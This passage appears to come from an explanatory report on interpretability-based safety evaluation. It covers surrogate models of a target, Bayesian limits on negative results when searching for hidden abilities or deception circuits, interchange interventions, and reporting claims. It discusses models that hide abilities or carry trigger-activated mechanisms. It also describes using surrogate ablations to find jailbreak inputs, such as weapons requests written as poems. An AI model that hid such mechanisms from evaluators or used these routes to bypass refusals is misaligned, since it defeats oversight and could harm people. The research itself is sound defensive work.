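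The check also goes out of date when the company trains a new checkpoint, because the surrogate still imitates the old one. The evaluator then has to ask for another sample of runs.

### When a test on a surrogate finds nothing

A positive result on a surrogate suggests a particular perturbation to try on the target, but a negative result doesn't. The target may also have a mechanism that the surrogate lacks, which is part of the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a surrogate can therefore say only that they didn't find any there, which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

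A negative result can mean that the target lacks the mechanism being tested for, that the surrogate failed to reproduce it, or that the search missed it in the surrogate. The result is more reassuring the more likely the test was to find the mechanism if the target had it.

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a target hides an ability. On models with a deliberately planted mechanism, their method finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator searches a same-weights copy and finds nothing, the chance falls to

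$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

If the surrogate reproduces the target's hidden mechanisms only half the time, the method finds only 40% of them and the chance falls to about 6%. If training never reproduces them, the chance stays at 10%. The 80% is also uncertain, since planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, or harder, as the blue team discovered with Cedar and Oak.

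Researchers can miss mechanisms even when they search the target's own weights. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a harmless-looking label may contribute to deception, and that a backup pathway may take over after researchers remove the main circuit. They also cite work on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained how these networks worked, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete, and a third found both teams' explanations incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report which parts of the model they examined and with what tools. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

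### Interchange interventions

Barez and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with the proxy fidelity problem. The more developed is interchange intervention, which runs the same activation patch in both models. Suppose part $V$ of the surrogate seems to record whether a request is harmful, and $\pi(V)$ is the matching part of the target:

1. Choose a base prompt $b$, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and a source prompt $s$, such as a question about how to kill a neighbour.
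2. In the surrogate, patch the value of $V$ from the run on $s$ into the run on $b$.
3. Do the same in the target with $\pi(V)$.
4. Repeat for many pairs of prompts and count how often the two outputs agree.

If both parts record harmfulness, both models should now refuse the harmless question about Python. With $N$ pairs of prompts, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big\{S_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = T_{\pi(V) \leftarrow \pi(V)(s)}(b)\big\}$$

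Each model receives a value it produced on a real prompt, so the test avoids the unnatural inputs that setting a component to zero can create. Developers can also use disagreements as a training loss, which pushes the surrogate to respond to patches as the target does. Both testing and training require access to the target's internals, so an outside evaluator would need the company's help.

Interchange interventions can test only the parts the surrogate has. An evaluator can partly get around this by patching every matched part of the target at once. Suppose the target's refusal score is 6 for the question about the neighbour and −2 for the one about Python. If patching all the matched parts raises the second score to only 4, they account for 6 of the 8 points between the two scores. The other 2 points probably come from something the surrogate lacks or the map puts in the wrong place. This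 test would still miss a mechanism that is inactive on both prompts, such as one activated by a trigger phrase.

The other suggestion is a theory that bounds how much the proxy's internal computations can differ from the target's when the proxy reconstructs the target to a given accuracy. Matching outputs alone can't provide such a bound, since networks A and B give the same output on every input but differ internally. A useful theory would have to start from a measure of the target's activations or weights.

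### What an evaluator can claim without a check

An evaluator who can't run anything on the target can report what happened in the surrogate and how the surrogate compares with the target from outside. A defensible report might read: "The surrogate and the target gave the same most likely token at 97% of positions in a sample of English customer-service chats. Ablating each of the surrogate's 40 most influential attention heads never raised its compliance with harmful requests above 2%. We did not perturb the target." The evaluator can't conclude that the target's refusals are robust, or estimate the probability that they are, because the 97% figure measures agreement only when neither model is perturbed.

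They can also criticise a method, as the UK AI Security Institute's team did with GLM-5, and ask a company that relies on that method to show that its own controls behave better.

The evaluator can sometimes use a surrogate result to predict how the deployed model will respond to certain inputs. If ablating a component makes the surrogate comply with weapons requests, and that component is normally inactive on requests written as poems, the evaluator can send the deployed model weapons requests written as poems. If it complies, they have found a real weakness, whatever the mechanism. If it refuses, the prediction was wrong, but ablating the component in the deployed model may still have the same effect as in the surrogate.
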